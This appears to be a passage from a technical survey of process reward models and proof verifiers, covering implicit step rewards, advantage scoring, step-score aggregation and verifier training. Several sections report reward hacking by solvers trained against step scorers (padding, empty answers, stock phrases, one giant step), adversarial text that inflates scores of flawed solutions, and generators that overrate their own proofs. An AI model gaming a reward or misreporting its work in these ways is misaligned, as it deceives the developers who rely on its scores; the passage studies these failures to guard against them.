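### Step scores from answer labels alone

*Implicit process rewards* need neither annotators nor rollouts. Developers start with two copies of a language model, keep one fixed as a reference, and train the other on answer labels. They define the score of a whole response as

*β* log(*π*(response) / *π*_ref(response)),

where *π* and *π*_ref are the probabilities that the trained copy and the reference give to the response, and *β* is a constant. Training raises this score for responses with right answers and lowers it for the others. Because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the logarithm splits into a sum with one part for each step. That part is the step's implicit reward. A step that the trained copy finds twice as likely as the reference does gets *β* log 2, and a step that it finds half as likely gets −*β* log 2.

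PRIME, a training method from 2025, uses rewards of this kind. They are easy to obtain, but the way they divide credit among steps is only as informative as what the model has learned from the answers. Zhang and colleagues tested EurusPRM, a pair of scorers built this way. Both had an F1 of about 31% on the first-error test, partly because they reported errors in most of the error-free solutions. They also chose worse answers than majority voting.

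### Scoring progress

Zhang and colleagues consider rollout labels flawed because they measure value, when a PRM should measure correctness. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that correctness is the wrong target if the aim is to find right answers, because a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to a solution. They also object to using value, but on the grounds that it gives a step credit for the quality of the steps before it.

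In their example, a search is comparing steps that continue two different partial traces. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and the other raises it by 0.20. The harmful step can still have the higher value if its trace was more promising to begin with. They therefore score the step by its advantage,

*A*(step *t*) = *Q*(after step *t*) − *Q*(after step *t* − 1),

where *Q* is the value.

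A step's advantage depends on which model writes the continuations, which Setlur and colleagues call the *prover*. A very strong prover would give Ana's change as 8 after either 4 × 3 = 12 or 4 × 3 = 14, so both steps would have an advantage of about 0. The advantages would also be about 0 with a very weak prover, because it would fail after both steps. A useful prover succeeds after the correct step but fails after the wrong one, and it can be weaker than the model whose steps it scores. In reinforcement learning, using the model being trained as its own prover gives the same update as using the outcome reward alone.

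They combined the two measures into *Q* + *αA*, where *Q* comes from the model being improved, *A* comes from the prover, and *α* sets the weight given to progress. With Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, a search guided by this score was more than 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among complete solutions, for the same amount of computation. The two methods differ in both the scorer and the search procedure, so the advantage scores may not account for the whole gain.

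The better target depends on the use. A teacher who shows Ana's sum to a class needs every line to be correct, but in a search for the answer, a false line is acceptable if it helps reach that answer. In some tasks, correctness is hard to judge directly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when a model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks instead of solving mathematics problems, it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, and developers have to estimate this from how the task turns out.

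### Combining step scores

To choose between whole traces, developers have to turn each trace's step scores into one number, usually the product, the minimum or the last score.

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product estimates the probability that the whole trace is free of errors. But it penalizes long traces. If every step scores 0.98, a trace of 10 steps gets 0.82 and a trace of 50 steps gets 0.36. The minimum avoids this by using only the lowest step score. Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the two, with 78.2% for the product and 77.6% for the minimum. With labels like those of Uesato and colleagues, which record whether all the steps *so far* are correct, the last score already covers the whole trace, and multiplying the scores would count any doubt about an early step repeatedly.

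PRMs trained on rollouts predict whether the final answer will be correct, so their step scores shouldn't be multiplied together. A low score early in a trace may mean only that the problem is hard. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing answers by the last score worked best for these PRMs, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from annotators or a judge.

Using only the last score, however, ignores the scores of earlier steps. If a PRM reproduced the values in the table for Ana's change, trace A would score 0.875 and then 1, and trace B would score 0.375 and then 1. The minimum and the product would rank trace A higher, but the last score would rank the two equally. A PRM used this way is close to an ORM. Some PRMs behave like ORMs even with the other rules. Four of the openly available PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined gave their lowest score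 to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

### Unjustified steps and repaired mistakes

Some steps are true but unjustified, such as a correct formula stated without a derivation. Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to count a step as wrong if it leaves out a justification that the solution needs. How much justification a solution needs is partly a matter of taste. In one example from Lightman and colleagues, their PRM did not flag a strangely justified step and flagged only the false factorisation after it.

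Rollouts can't detect the miracle steps that Mang and colleagues found, where the right answer appears after working that doesn't lead to it. These steps would get the highest possible label, because every continuation that keeps the answer succeeds. Steps that draw on documents raise a similar problem, since they can be logical without being supported by the retrieved passages, or the reverse. *PRO-Step* (2026) therefore trains its PRM to check both.

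First-error labels and rollout labels disagree in the opposite direction when a later step corrects a mistake. If the first line of a trace contains the mistake 4 × 3 = 14 and a later line corrects it to 12, a first-error rule marks the trace wrong from the first line onward. Labels based on rollouts from the end of each line would probably be fairly high for the mistake and even higher for the correction.

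Many PRMs were trained on data that contains no such recovery. In most of PRM800K, the labels end at the first negative step, and Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first one labelled 0. The solutions in *ProcessBench* are also short, averaging between 5 and 9 steps, so a high score on it doesn't show that a PRM can judge the long, self-correcting traces of reasoning models.

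## Training a model against a step scorer

When a process reward model (PRM) is used only to choose between finished solutions, its scores don't change what the solver writes. In reinforcement learning, the solver is updated after every batch of scores and writes more of whatever scored well. A scoring error that is rare on ordinary solutions can then become common, because training moves the solver towards text that triggers it. DeepSeek abandoned PRMs in large-scale training partly for this reason. Searching among partial solutions can also select text that the PRM scores wrongly.

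### From step scores to updates

With a PRM, GRPO no longer has to give every token in a rollout the same advantage. If *r*ₜ is the PRM's score for step *t*, the usual method credits the step with its own score and all the later ones,

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *γ* is at most 1 and reduces the weight of later scores. Training then subtracts a baseline, such as the average for other rollouts, and makes steps with a positive result more likely.

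Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this sum is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. They replace it with the lowest score from step *t* onwards, and give no credit or blame to steps after the worst one. Suppose a PRM with scores from −1 to 1 reads a version of trace B that has two harmless opening lines. With *γ* = 1 and no baseline, the credits are:

| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
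|---|---|---|---|
| "First find the cost, then subtract it" | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| "Ana pays with 20 dollars" | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 4 × 3 = 14 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 20 − 14 = 8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Rewarding the sum of the step scores makes the opening lines more likely and the calculations less likely, so the model can learn to plan without ever calculating. It also encourages padding, since every extra harmless line adds 0.9 to the reward. Rewarding the minimum score makes every step up to the mistake less likely, and padding doesn't increase the reward.

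Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels of PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they used the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. When they used the minimum score, the model improved steadily for 200 training steps and needed about 30% as many as training that rewarded only the final answer to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. But at about step 270, the PRM's reward rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The same thing happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

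Cheng and colleagues saw three kinds of reward hacking. Some models planned without solving. Others put everything into one enormous step, because one way of calculating the baseline penalised solutions with more steps. A third group wrote only "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this third kind to the fact that a process reward model (PRM) scores each step from the text so far, so the score cannot reflect that no solution will follow.

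Summing causes a different problem when the scores measure value, the chance of reaching the right answer. In the earlier example, that chance was 0.875 after 4 × 3 = 12, so each step that restated the 12 would add another 0.875 to the reward. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) that rewarding values can produce a policy whose true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least a third of a point below the best policy's. They also prove that rewarding advantages leaves the best policy unchanged. A restatement has an advantage of 0 because it doesn't change the chance of success, and the advantages in a trace add up to its final result minus the chance of success at the start.

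### High scores without right answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of open PRM. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step. Qwen's PRM looks for the first error, so they used its lowest score for any step. They had GPT-4o alter solutions from *ProcessBench* in eight ways, four of which changed only the style. The table shows the average change in score for the 7-billion-parameter version of each PRM.

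| Alteration | Qwen's PRM | Skywork's PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swapping in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding a false assumption to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

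Style mostly had no effect on either PRM's scores, as it should. Faulty logic affected them unevenly. Qwen's PRM scored some false assumptions much lower and others hardly lower at all. The paper's results on unrelated questions are inconsistent. According to its text, Skywork's PRM reliably detects them and Qwen's largely misses them, but its averages show a larger drop for Qwen's.

Tiwari and colleagues also looked for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. They succeeded against a Skywork PRM with 1.5 billion parameters, had little success against the larger Skywork PRM, and failed against Qwen's PRM.

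They then trained a small solver, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using a PRM's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one problem in 30. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's summary describes the two results together as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

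The solver trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning, while the one trained on Qwen's scores ended up writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematical error for an error-detecting PRM to penalize.

Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the Skywork gain came from style by rephrasing the trained solver's answers to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the original solver, 0.641 for the trained solver and 0.472 for the trained solver's rephrased answers. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, since the trained solver still got almost nothing right. The 43% is also uncertain, because the researchers did not rephrase the original solver's answers for comparison.

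Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for Qwen's PRM, whose score fell by 0.85 when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. AIME is also very hard for a solver this small, so the PRM had few correct solutions to favour. Cheng and colleagues' stronger solver made real progress before it started exploiting the reward. Still, *VeriGate* also found a gap between reward and accuracy. When a PRM's score replaced the outcome reward, the score rose rapidly while the share of right answers stayed nearly flat.

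Scores that are too high are more dangerous in training than scores that are too low. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that rejecting a correct step may only force the solver to explore more, while accepting a wrong one can reinforce it. The paper's training method reduced the share of wrong steps that a PRM accepted on the benchmark PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%.

The effect of rewarding steps is usually hard to separate from the effect of a flawed scorer, because nobody knows the true score of every step. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where a program can compute the true score. A model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a request, citing features such as the user's role, and the program determines which features the decision depended on. Training on this exact score raised a 4-billion-parameter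 model's result on unfamiliar policies from 0.731 to 0.871.

They also trained the model on a more generous score, which checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to cite too many features, in one case eight where three mattered. Its reward reached 0.940 while its exact score fell to 0.667. The effect went in the same direction across other models and training set-ups, but its size varied. The task is simpler than a long derivation, since the order of the cited features doesn't matter. But the result shows that rewarding the content of an explanation can work when the score is exact, and that a generous score can make the explanations worse.

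### A scorer trained without labels

Most PRMs learn from annotators, a judge or known answers. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use none of these. They take a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and show it a solution with "+" after each step before a suspected error and "−" after the suspected step *j*. The score for that position is

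*S*(*j*) = log *p*ⱼ(−) + Σₜ log *p*ₜ(+),

where the sum covers the steps before *j*, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to each sign. A high score means that the model finds *j* a plausible place for the first error.

They score about 13 solutions together, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones, and then train a PRM to choose error positions with high joint scores. The PRM can also get a high joint score by giving every solution the same verdict, such as "no error", so they penalize batches in which nearly all the verdicts are "no error" or "error in the first step".

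The resulting PRM had an average F1 of about 48% on *ProcessBench*, compared with about 37% for the same language model judging solutions one at a time. Zhang and colleagues' PRM reached 56.5% with human labels, but it started from a different model.

Gadetsky and colleagues used the minimum method for reinforcement learning and compared their unsupervised PRM with one that differed only in learning from PRM800K's human labels. Two solvers specialised in mathematics completed training with the unsupervised PRM without any sign of hacking. The smaller one averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when trained on answers alone. With the human-labelled PRM, the larger solver collapsed within 50 updates and the smaller one after several hundred.

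Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose solver, hacked both PRMs. With the human-labelled PRM, it began giving empty or nearly empty answers after about 30 updates. With the unsupervised PRM, after about 100 updates, it began writing one correct opening step and then stopping. For example, when asked for the sum of the values of *n* for which |2*n* − 7| = 3, it wrote only the two cases, 2*n* − 7 = 3 and 2*n* − 7 = −3, and scored 0.99.

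To explain the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues had the unsupervised PRM label PRM800K and trained another PRM on those labels by ordinary fine-tuning. The empty answers disappeared, but the solver now wrote its whole solution as one long step. The answer can still be right, but the PRM no longer has separate steps to score. They conclude that the kind of hacking depends mainly on the labels rather than on how the PRM learned from them. They don't know what makes the model's own labels more robust than human ones.

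### Keeping the answer in charge

A developer who has some answer keys can combine the PRM's scores with checks of the final answer. When Cheng and colleagues did this for 10% of the problems, training remained stable, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3% on the five benchmarks. They report 48.3% with answer checks alone and 49.3% with the PRM alone, though the individual scores behind the 49.3% also average 48.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from AMC 2023, where the model solved nine more of only 40 problems. The combination also scored 2 to 4 points higher for two other solvers, and those gains varied less between tests.

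Gadetsky and colleagues added answer checks for the same share of problems and found that these few checks did not reliably delay hacking. One solver started hacking earlier.

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, check every answer and limit what the PRM can add. Their method, PROGRS, gives rollout *i* the advantage

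*A*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ(outcome) + *λS*ᵢ if its answer is right, and

*A*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ(outcome) + *λ*(*S*ᵢ − *μ*) if it is wrong.

Here *S*ᵢ is the PRM's score for the whole trace, reduced if the scores of neighbouring steps differ a lot. *μ* is the average *S* among the wrong rollouts for that problem, and *λ* sets the PRM's influence. The PRM can therefore rank the wrong rollouts against one another but can't reward them as a group.

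In one of their examples, the task is to maximise (*wx* + *xy* + *yz*)/(*w*² + *x*² + *y*² + *z*²) for positive numbers. The solver assumes all four numbers are equal and gets 3/4, although the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The solution is tidy, and the PRM scores it 0.736. The other wrong attempts are tidy too, and *μ* is 0.643, so the bonus before weighting by *λ* is only 0.093.

With a solver of 1.5 billion parameters and eight rollouts per problem, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500. Training on answers alone reached 68.4% with eight rollouts and 69.7% with sixteen. Without subtracting *μ*, PROGRS reached 67.8%, slightly worse than training on answers alone. Subtracting *μ* only from the wrong rollouts also removes a push towards wrong answers, which better explains why the subtraction matters so much than noise reduction does. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe it as reducing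 noise without changing the average update, which would be true if they subtracted *μ* from every rollout.

The results for a 7-billion-parameter solver are mixed. Training with PROGRS produced a higher score on MATH-500 than training on answers alone (81.5% vs. 77.3%), but a lower score on AMC 2023 (57.0% vs. 66.0%). These comparisons don't account for the compute used to run the PRM.

When every attempt at a problem fails, the answer check gives no signal, so the PRM's ranking alone determines what the solver learns. *VeriGate* uses its PRM only when the answer check gives no signal, and its solver showed much less reward hacking than one trained on PRM scores throughout. But in these cases, no correct answer is available to offset the PRM's errors.

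### Updating the scorer

Another remedy is to keep training the scorer as the solver changes. PRIME, the method based on implicit step rewards, does this. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it recalculates the rewards for each batch of rollouts. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a PRIME model averaged 48.9%, about the same as their answer-only model, but the two had different training data, so the result is weak evidence about the value of the updates. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) counts it as an advantage that the scorer is easy to update, but argues that the step rewards need to become more accurate.

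*Cooper* (2025) found that training a solver and a scorer together countered the hacking that occurred with a fixed scorer. But its scorer compares whole responses with a reference answer and doesn't judge steps, so the result may not apply to PRMs.

*V₁* (2026) jointly trains one model to write programs and to compare pairs of them. Because the same model does both, it could make the comparison easier by writing empty programs if the training included pairs in which both programs were wrong. *V₁* therefore uses only pairs with at least one correct program, which again requires a reliable check of the final result.

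### Whether rewarding steps is safer

In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI argued that rewarding steps has a safety benefit as well as improving accuracy. Rewarding steps trains a model to follow reasoning that people endorse, which OpenAI expected to be easier to interpret and more likely to be aligned with what people want. Rewarding only answers may reinforce a bad process that happens to work. Developers call the performance lost by making a model safer an *alignment tax*. OpenAI described the tax here as negative, because its PRM chose right answers more often than its outcome reward model.

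The claim about endorsement is true of the labels but not necessarily of the trained model. The PRM supplies the reward during training, and the solver can find text that the PRM scores highly but no annotator would accept. Gadetsky and colleagues' PRM gave empty answers a reward of about 0.65, although it was trained on OpenAI's human labels. OpenAI's experiment couldn't have revealed this problem because it used the PRM to choose among sampled solutions, not to train the solver. Many later PRMs learn from rollouts, so no person endorses any step.

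A model could be misaligned even if people would endorse every step it writes. OpenAI's labellers judged whether steps in mathematics were correct and useful, so their labels concern soundness. Mang and colleagues' rubric reward greatly increased the share of problems solved with valid working, which is some evidence that rewarding the reasoning improves soundness. But any such reward would give trace C full marks, although its steps did not produce the answer. A model could also learn to leave out whatever a reader would object to, which is partly why Puerto and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning on traces.

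OpenAI claimed a negative tax on performance only for mathematics and didn't know how far the result would generalise. In later experiments, training with a PRM alone has often collapsed. Small models have done better with a PRM and answer checks together than with answer checks alone, but that combination still rewards correct answers reached by a bad process. The safety argument therefore best supports checking the steps as well as the answer, using a scorer that the solver can't easily exploit.

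### How much data step labels save

One might expect learning from answers alone to need far more data, because a single score has to account for many steps. The main theorem of Jia and colleagues says that, under certain conditions, it doesn't. They start with *N* recorded attempts of *H* steps each, for which only the total reward is known. They fit a reward for each kind of step so that the sums match the totals, and then use those fitted rewards to predict how well any new policy would do. With high probability, the error is at most a constant times

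*H*^(3/2) · √(*C* log(|*R*|/*δ*)/*N*),

where |*R*| is the number of candidate reward functions and *δ* is the chance that the bound fails. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the recorded attempts did.

It matters that *C* compares single steps, because earlier analyses suggested that learning from totals would require good coverage of whole attempts, which can be exponentially harder. Learning from step rewards also depends on *C*, so the theorem gives the two methods similar guarantees, apart from factors that grow as a power of *H*. Those factors can be large. Keeping this bound the same for attempts ten times as long would require 1,000 times as many attempts.

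The theorem assumes that the data were collected in advance, that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. It helps most when different attempts pass through the same situations, as when two routes reach the same square on a board. In a language model, the situation is normally all the text so far, so once two traces differ, they never share a situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then amounts to coverage of whole attempts. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each of 20 steps in a trace, *C* is at least 2²⁰, or about a million. The guarantee is then weak for step labels too, so this doesn't show that they are better.

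The theorem also doesn't cover soundness. More data on final answers won't distinguish trace B from trace A, but an annotator who marks 4 × 3 = 14 as false adds information that the final answer doesn't contain.

Reasoning models also usually learn from attempts they generate during training, not from a fixed collection. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* and found that learning from outcomes can still be efficient under suitable coverage conditions. But they constructed a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on *d* unknown numbers, where the number of attempts needed grows roughly as *d*² with step rewards and exponentially in *d* with outcome rewards. This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that mathematics or programming tasks resemble it.

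## Verifiers that write out their objections

A PRM gives each step a number but no reason. If it scores 4 × 3 = 14 at 0.1, a developer can't tell whether the multiplication or something irrelevant, such as the layout, lowered the score. A newer kind of verifier is a reasoning model that writes out its checks of a solution, names the faults it finds and then gives a verdict, so a person or another model can review its objections.

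Such verifiers are especially useful for proofs. Every attempt to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational ends with the same statement, whether the argument is good or bad, so a person or a verifier has to read the argument instead of comparing a final answer with a key.

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built an early verifier of this kind, called ThinkPRM. When they asked existing reasoning models to check solutions, some models started solving the problem themselves or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. So they had one model write many checks of solutions from PRM800K, kept 1,000 checks whose verdict on every step matched the human labels, and fine-tuned reasoning models on them. On the harder parts of *ProcessBench*, the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM, trained on checks covering about 8,000 step labels, beat a score-only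 PRM built from the same model with about 712,000 labels.

Writing out the checks takes more computation than producing a score. Khalifa and colleagues also found that once ThinkPRM had marked one step as incorrect, it became more likely to mark later steps as incorrect.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to check proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a DeepSeek model both to write proofs and to judge them. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of these:

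- **1** for a complete and rigorous proof
- **0.5** for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- **0** for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It writes an analysis and gives a score *s*′. If the experts' score is *s*, the verifier earns

*R*(score) = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|,

provided that its response has the required format.

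This reward doesn't depend on the verifier's reasons for its score. Suppose trace B is a flawed proof that the experts scored 0. A verifier that gives it a 0 earns the full reward whether it objects to 4 × 3 = 14 or accepts that line and wrongly objects that Ana paid with a 10-dollar note.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict the ratings. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it names are invented and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, it gets 1, unless it describes the proof inaccurately or its score doesn't fit the faults. The verifier's reward then became

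*R* = *R*(format) · *R*(score) · *R*(meta),

so the objection about the 10-dollar note would now earn nothing.

The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained about as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and these ratings, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than better analyses.

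Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, provide some evidence that rewarding a verifier for good reasons also improves its verdicts. They trained one verifier on verdicts alone and another on how well its whole analysis matched an expert's. In a test of only 94 proofs, the second verifier rejected 72.1% of the invalid ones, compared with 67.3% for the first, and accepted about the same share of the valid ones.

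### Rewarding a model for admitting its mistakes

Shao and colleagues next used the verifier's scores to train a proof writer, or *generator*. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded both parts of the response. The generator writes a proof, then an analysis *Z* with its own score *s*′. If *s* is now the verifier's score for the proof, the reward is

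*R* = *R*(format) · (0.76*s* + 0.24*R*_Z), where *R*_Z = (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) · *R*(meta).

The table shows the result for responses in the right format, assuming that any faults the generator names are real:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, fatal flaw | 0, admits the flaw | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.24 |
| 0, fatal flaw | 1, denies any flaw | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 | 0 |
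| 0.5, minor gap | 0.5, admits the gap | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5, minor gap | 1, denies any gap | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1, no flaw | 1, finds no flaw | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 | 1.00 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and a higher one still for repairing the flaw before answering. But the formula doesn't reward the generator for expressing uncertainty. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. The reward for self-assessment averages 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.144 if the generator claims a score of 1, but is at most 0.12 if it claims 0.5.

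### Labels from repeated checks

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find and expert labelling took longer. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling in three stages:

1. The verifier writes *n* separate analyses of a new proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model checks the objections *m* times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
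3. If at least *k* valid analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave it, that score becomes the label. If no objection survives, the label is 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but don't give a rate of agreement.

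For the hardest contest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. DeepSeek's own experts, rather than the contests' official markers, graded these proofs.

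Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, estimate that such a search could cost about 3,000 dollars per problem.

### Learning to judge steps from verdicts on answers

DeepSeek's method still began with expert scores. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier without step labels, using problems with a known final answer. Its method, TIPS, has a model write out a check of a solution, mark each step right or wrong, and then give a verdict on whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO gives the same credit to every token, so the written check and the step marks also become more likely whenever the verdict is correct.

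Training on 3,200 solutions with answer labels alone raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's F1 on *ProcessBench* from 60.3% to 85.2%. Implicit process rewards, which are learned from the same kind of labels, reached only 41.5% with a similar model and about 197,000 solutions. Writing out the check appears to be essential, since a non-reasoning version of the model gained 13.9 points with written checks but only 0.7 when it gave the labels directly.

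To test whether TIPS simply makes the model better at solving the problems, Fan and colleagues trained the non-reasoning version to solve problems instead of checking solutions. Its accuracy on AIME 2026 rose slightly, but its *ProcessBench* score fell by one point.

They also offer a theoretical explanation. Let *Z* be the written check, *Y* the true step labels, *D* the true verdict on the answer, and *R* what the model has computed from the problem and solution before it starts writing. They prove that

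*I*(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) ≥ *H*(*D* | *R*) − *H*_b(*P*ₑ) − *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*).

The left side measures how much information the check adds about the steps beyond what *R* contains. The first term on the right is the initial uncertainty about the verdict. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the verifier's error rate *P*ₑ, and the third is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once we know which steps are correct. The check must therefore contain information about the steps if the verdict is hard to guess, the verifier is usually right, and the steps largely determine whether the answer is correct.

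The verdict has only two possible values, so the right side cannot exceed one bit. One bit is enough to indicate that a solution contains an error, but generally not where the error is. The evidence that TIPS locates errors comes from the experiments, not from the theorem.

In one of those experiments, an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at judging final answers, while its judgments of steps briefly improved and then got worse. A verifier can also find the right step but explain the error incorrectly. Two annotators read the non-reasoning verifier's output on 60 solutions. It located the first error correctly in 47 cases but explained it correctly in only 38 of those.

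Khalifa and colleagues found that selecting training checks by the final answer alone gave a much worse verifier than selecting them by step labels. TIPS shows that answer labels can work well with reinforcement learning, but it doesn't test whether step labels would work better in the same set-up. The method also still needs experts to supply the correct verdict on each proof used in training.

### Rejecting a proof after any objection

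A verifier can read a proof several times and combine the verdicts. Majority voting helps little if each reading is likely to miss the error. Suppose a single reading finds a particular error 30% of the time. With eight independent readings, the chance that more than half find it is 6%, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof if any check objects. In their tests, majority voting made almost no difference, while this rule became more accurate as they added checks. But false objections accumulate too. If each check wrongly objects to a sound proof 5% of the time, the rule will reject that proof 34% of the time with eight independent checks.

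The most efficient version, *progressive* verification, checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first round that finds an error. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, three rounds raised the share of flawed solutions that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct solutions it accepted from 92% to 85%.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) also divides proofs, but first has a model rewrite them as self-contained modules. Each module states its own premises and conclusion, so the verifier can check it without the rest of the proof.

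Repeated checks by the same model are far from independent. Kong and colleagues applied the rejection rule to eight checks by their trained verifier. The share of invalid proofs it missed fell from 23% to 15%, whereas independent checks would have missed almost none. The share of valid proofs it accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%, although eight independent checks would have accepted 19%. The verifier evidently tends to repeat its verdict on a given proof, which limits both the benefit and the harm of repeating the check.

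### Missed and invented errors

Kong and colleagues also tested models from mid-2026 on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but accepted only 78.9% of the valid ones. When it wrongly rejected a proof, it was nearly always because it was too strict, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. Most of the errors it missed were faulty inferences or incomplete arguments.

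Models sometimes rejected invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. When Kong and colleagues counted a rejection as correct only if the model's analysis also agreed with an expert's, the share of invalid proofs correctly rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points across models. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%.

Experts also miss errors, so it is hard to count a verifier's false objections. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases where their method rejected a proof that a benchmark's graders had marked as fully correct. Of 20 such objections by GPT-5, nine identified a critical error the graders had missed, nine concerned minor faults, and two were nonsense. Of 20 by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 were nonsense. The researchers were judging their own method, but the difference between the models is large.

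Awarding partial credit is even harder. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in proofs for six olympiad problems and had two experts grade the 48 resulting proofs from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts' grades as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

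### Faults that the generator and verifier share

If the generator and verifier are the same model, the verifier may accept a false lemma for the same reason the generator wrote it. Repeated revision can make this worse, because the generator keeps changing whatever the verifier flags until the only faults left are ones the verifier misses.

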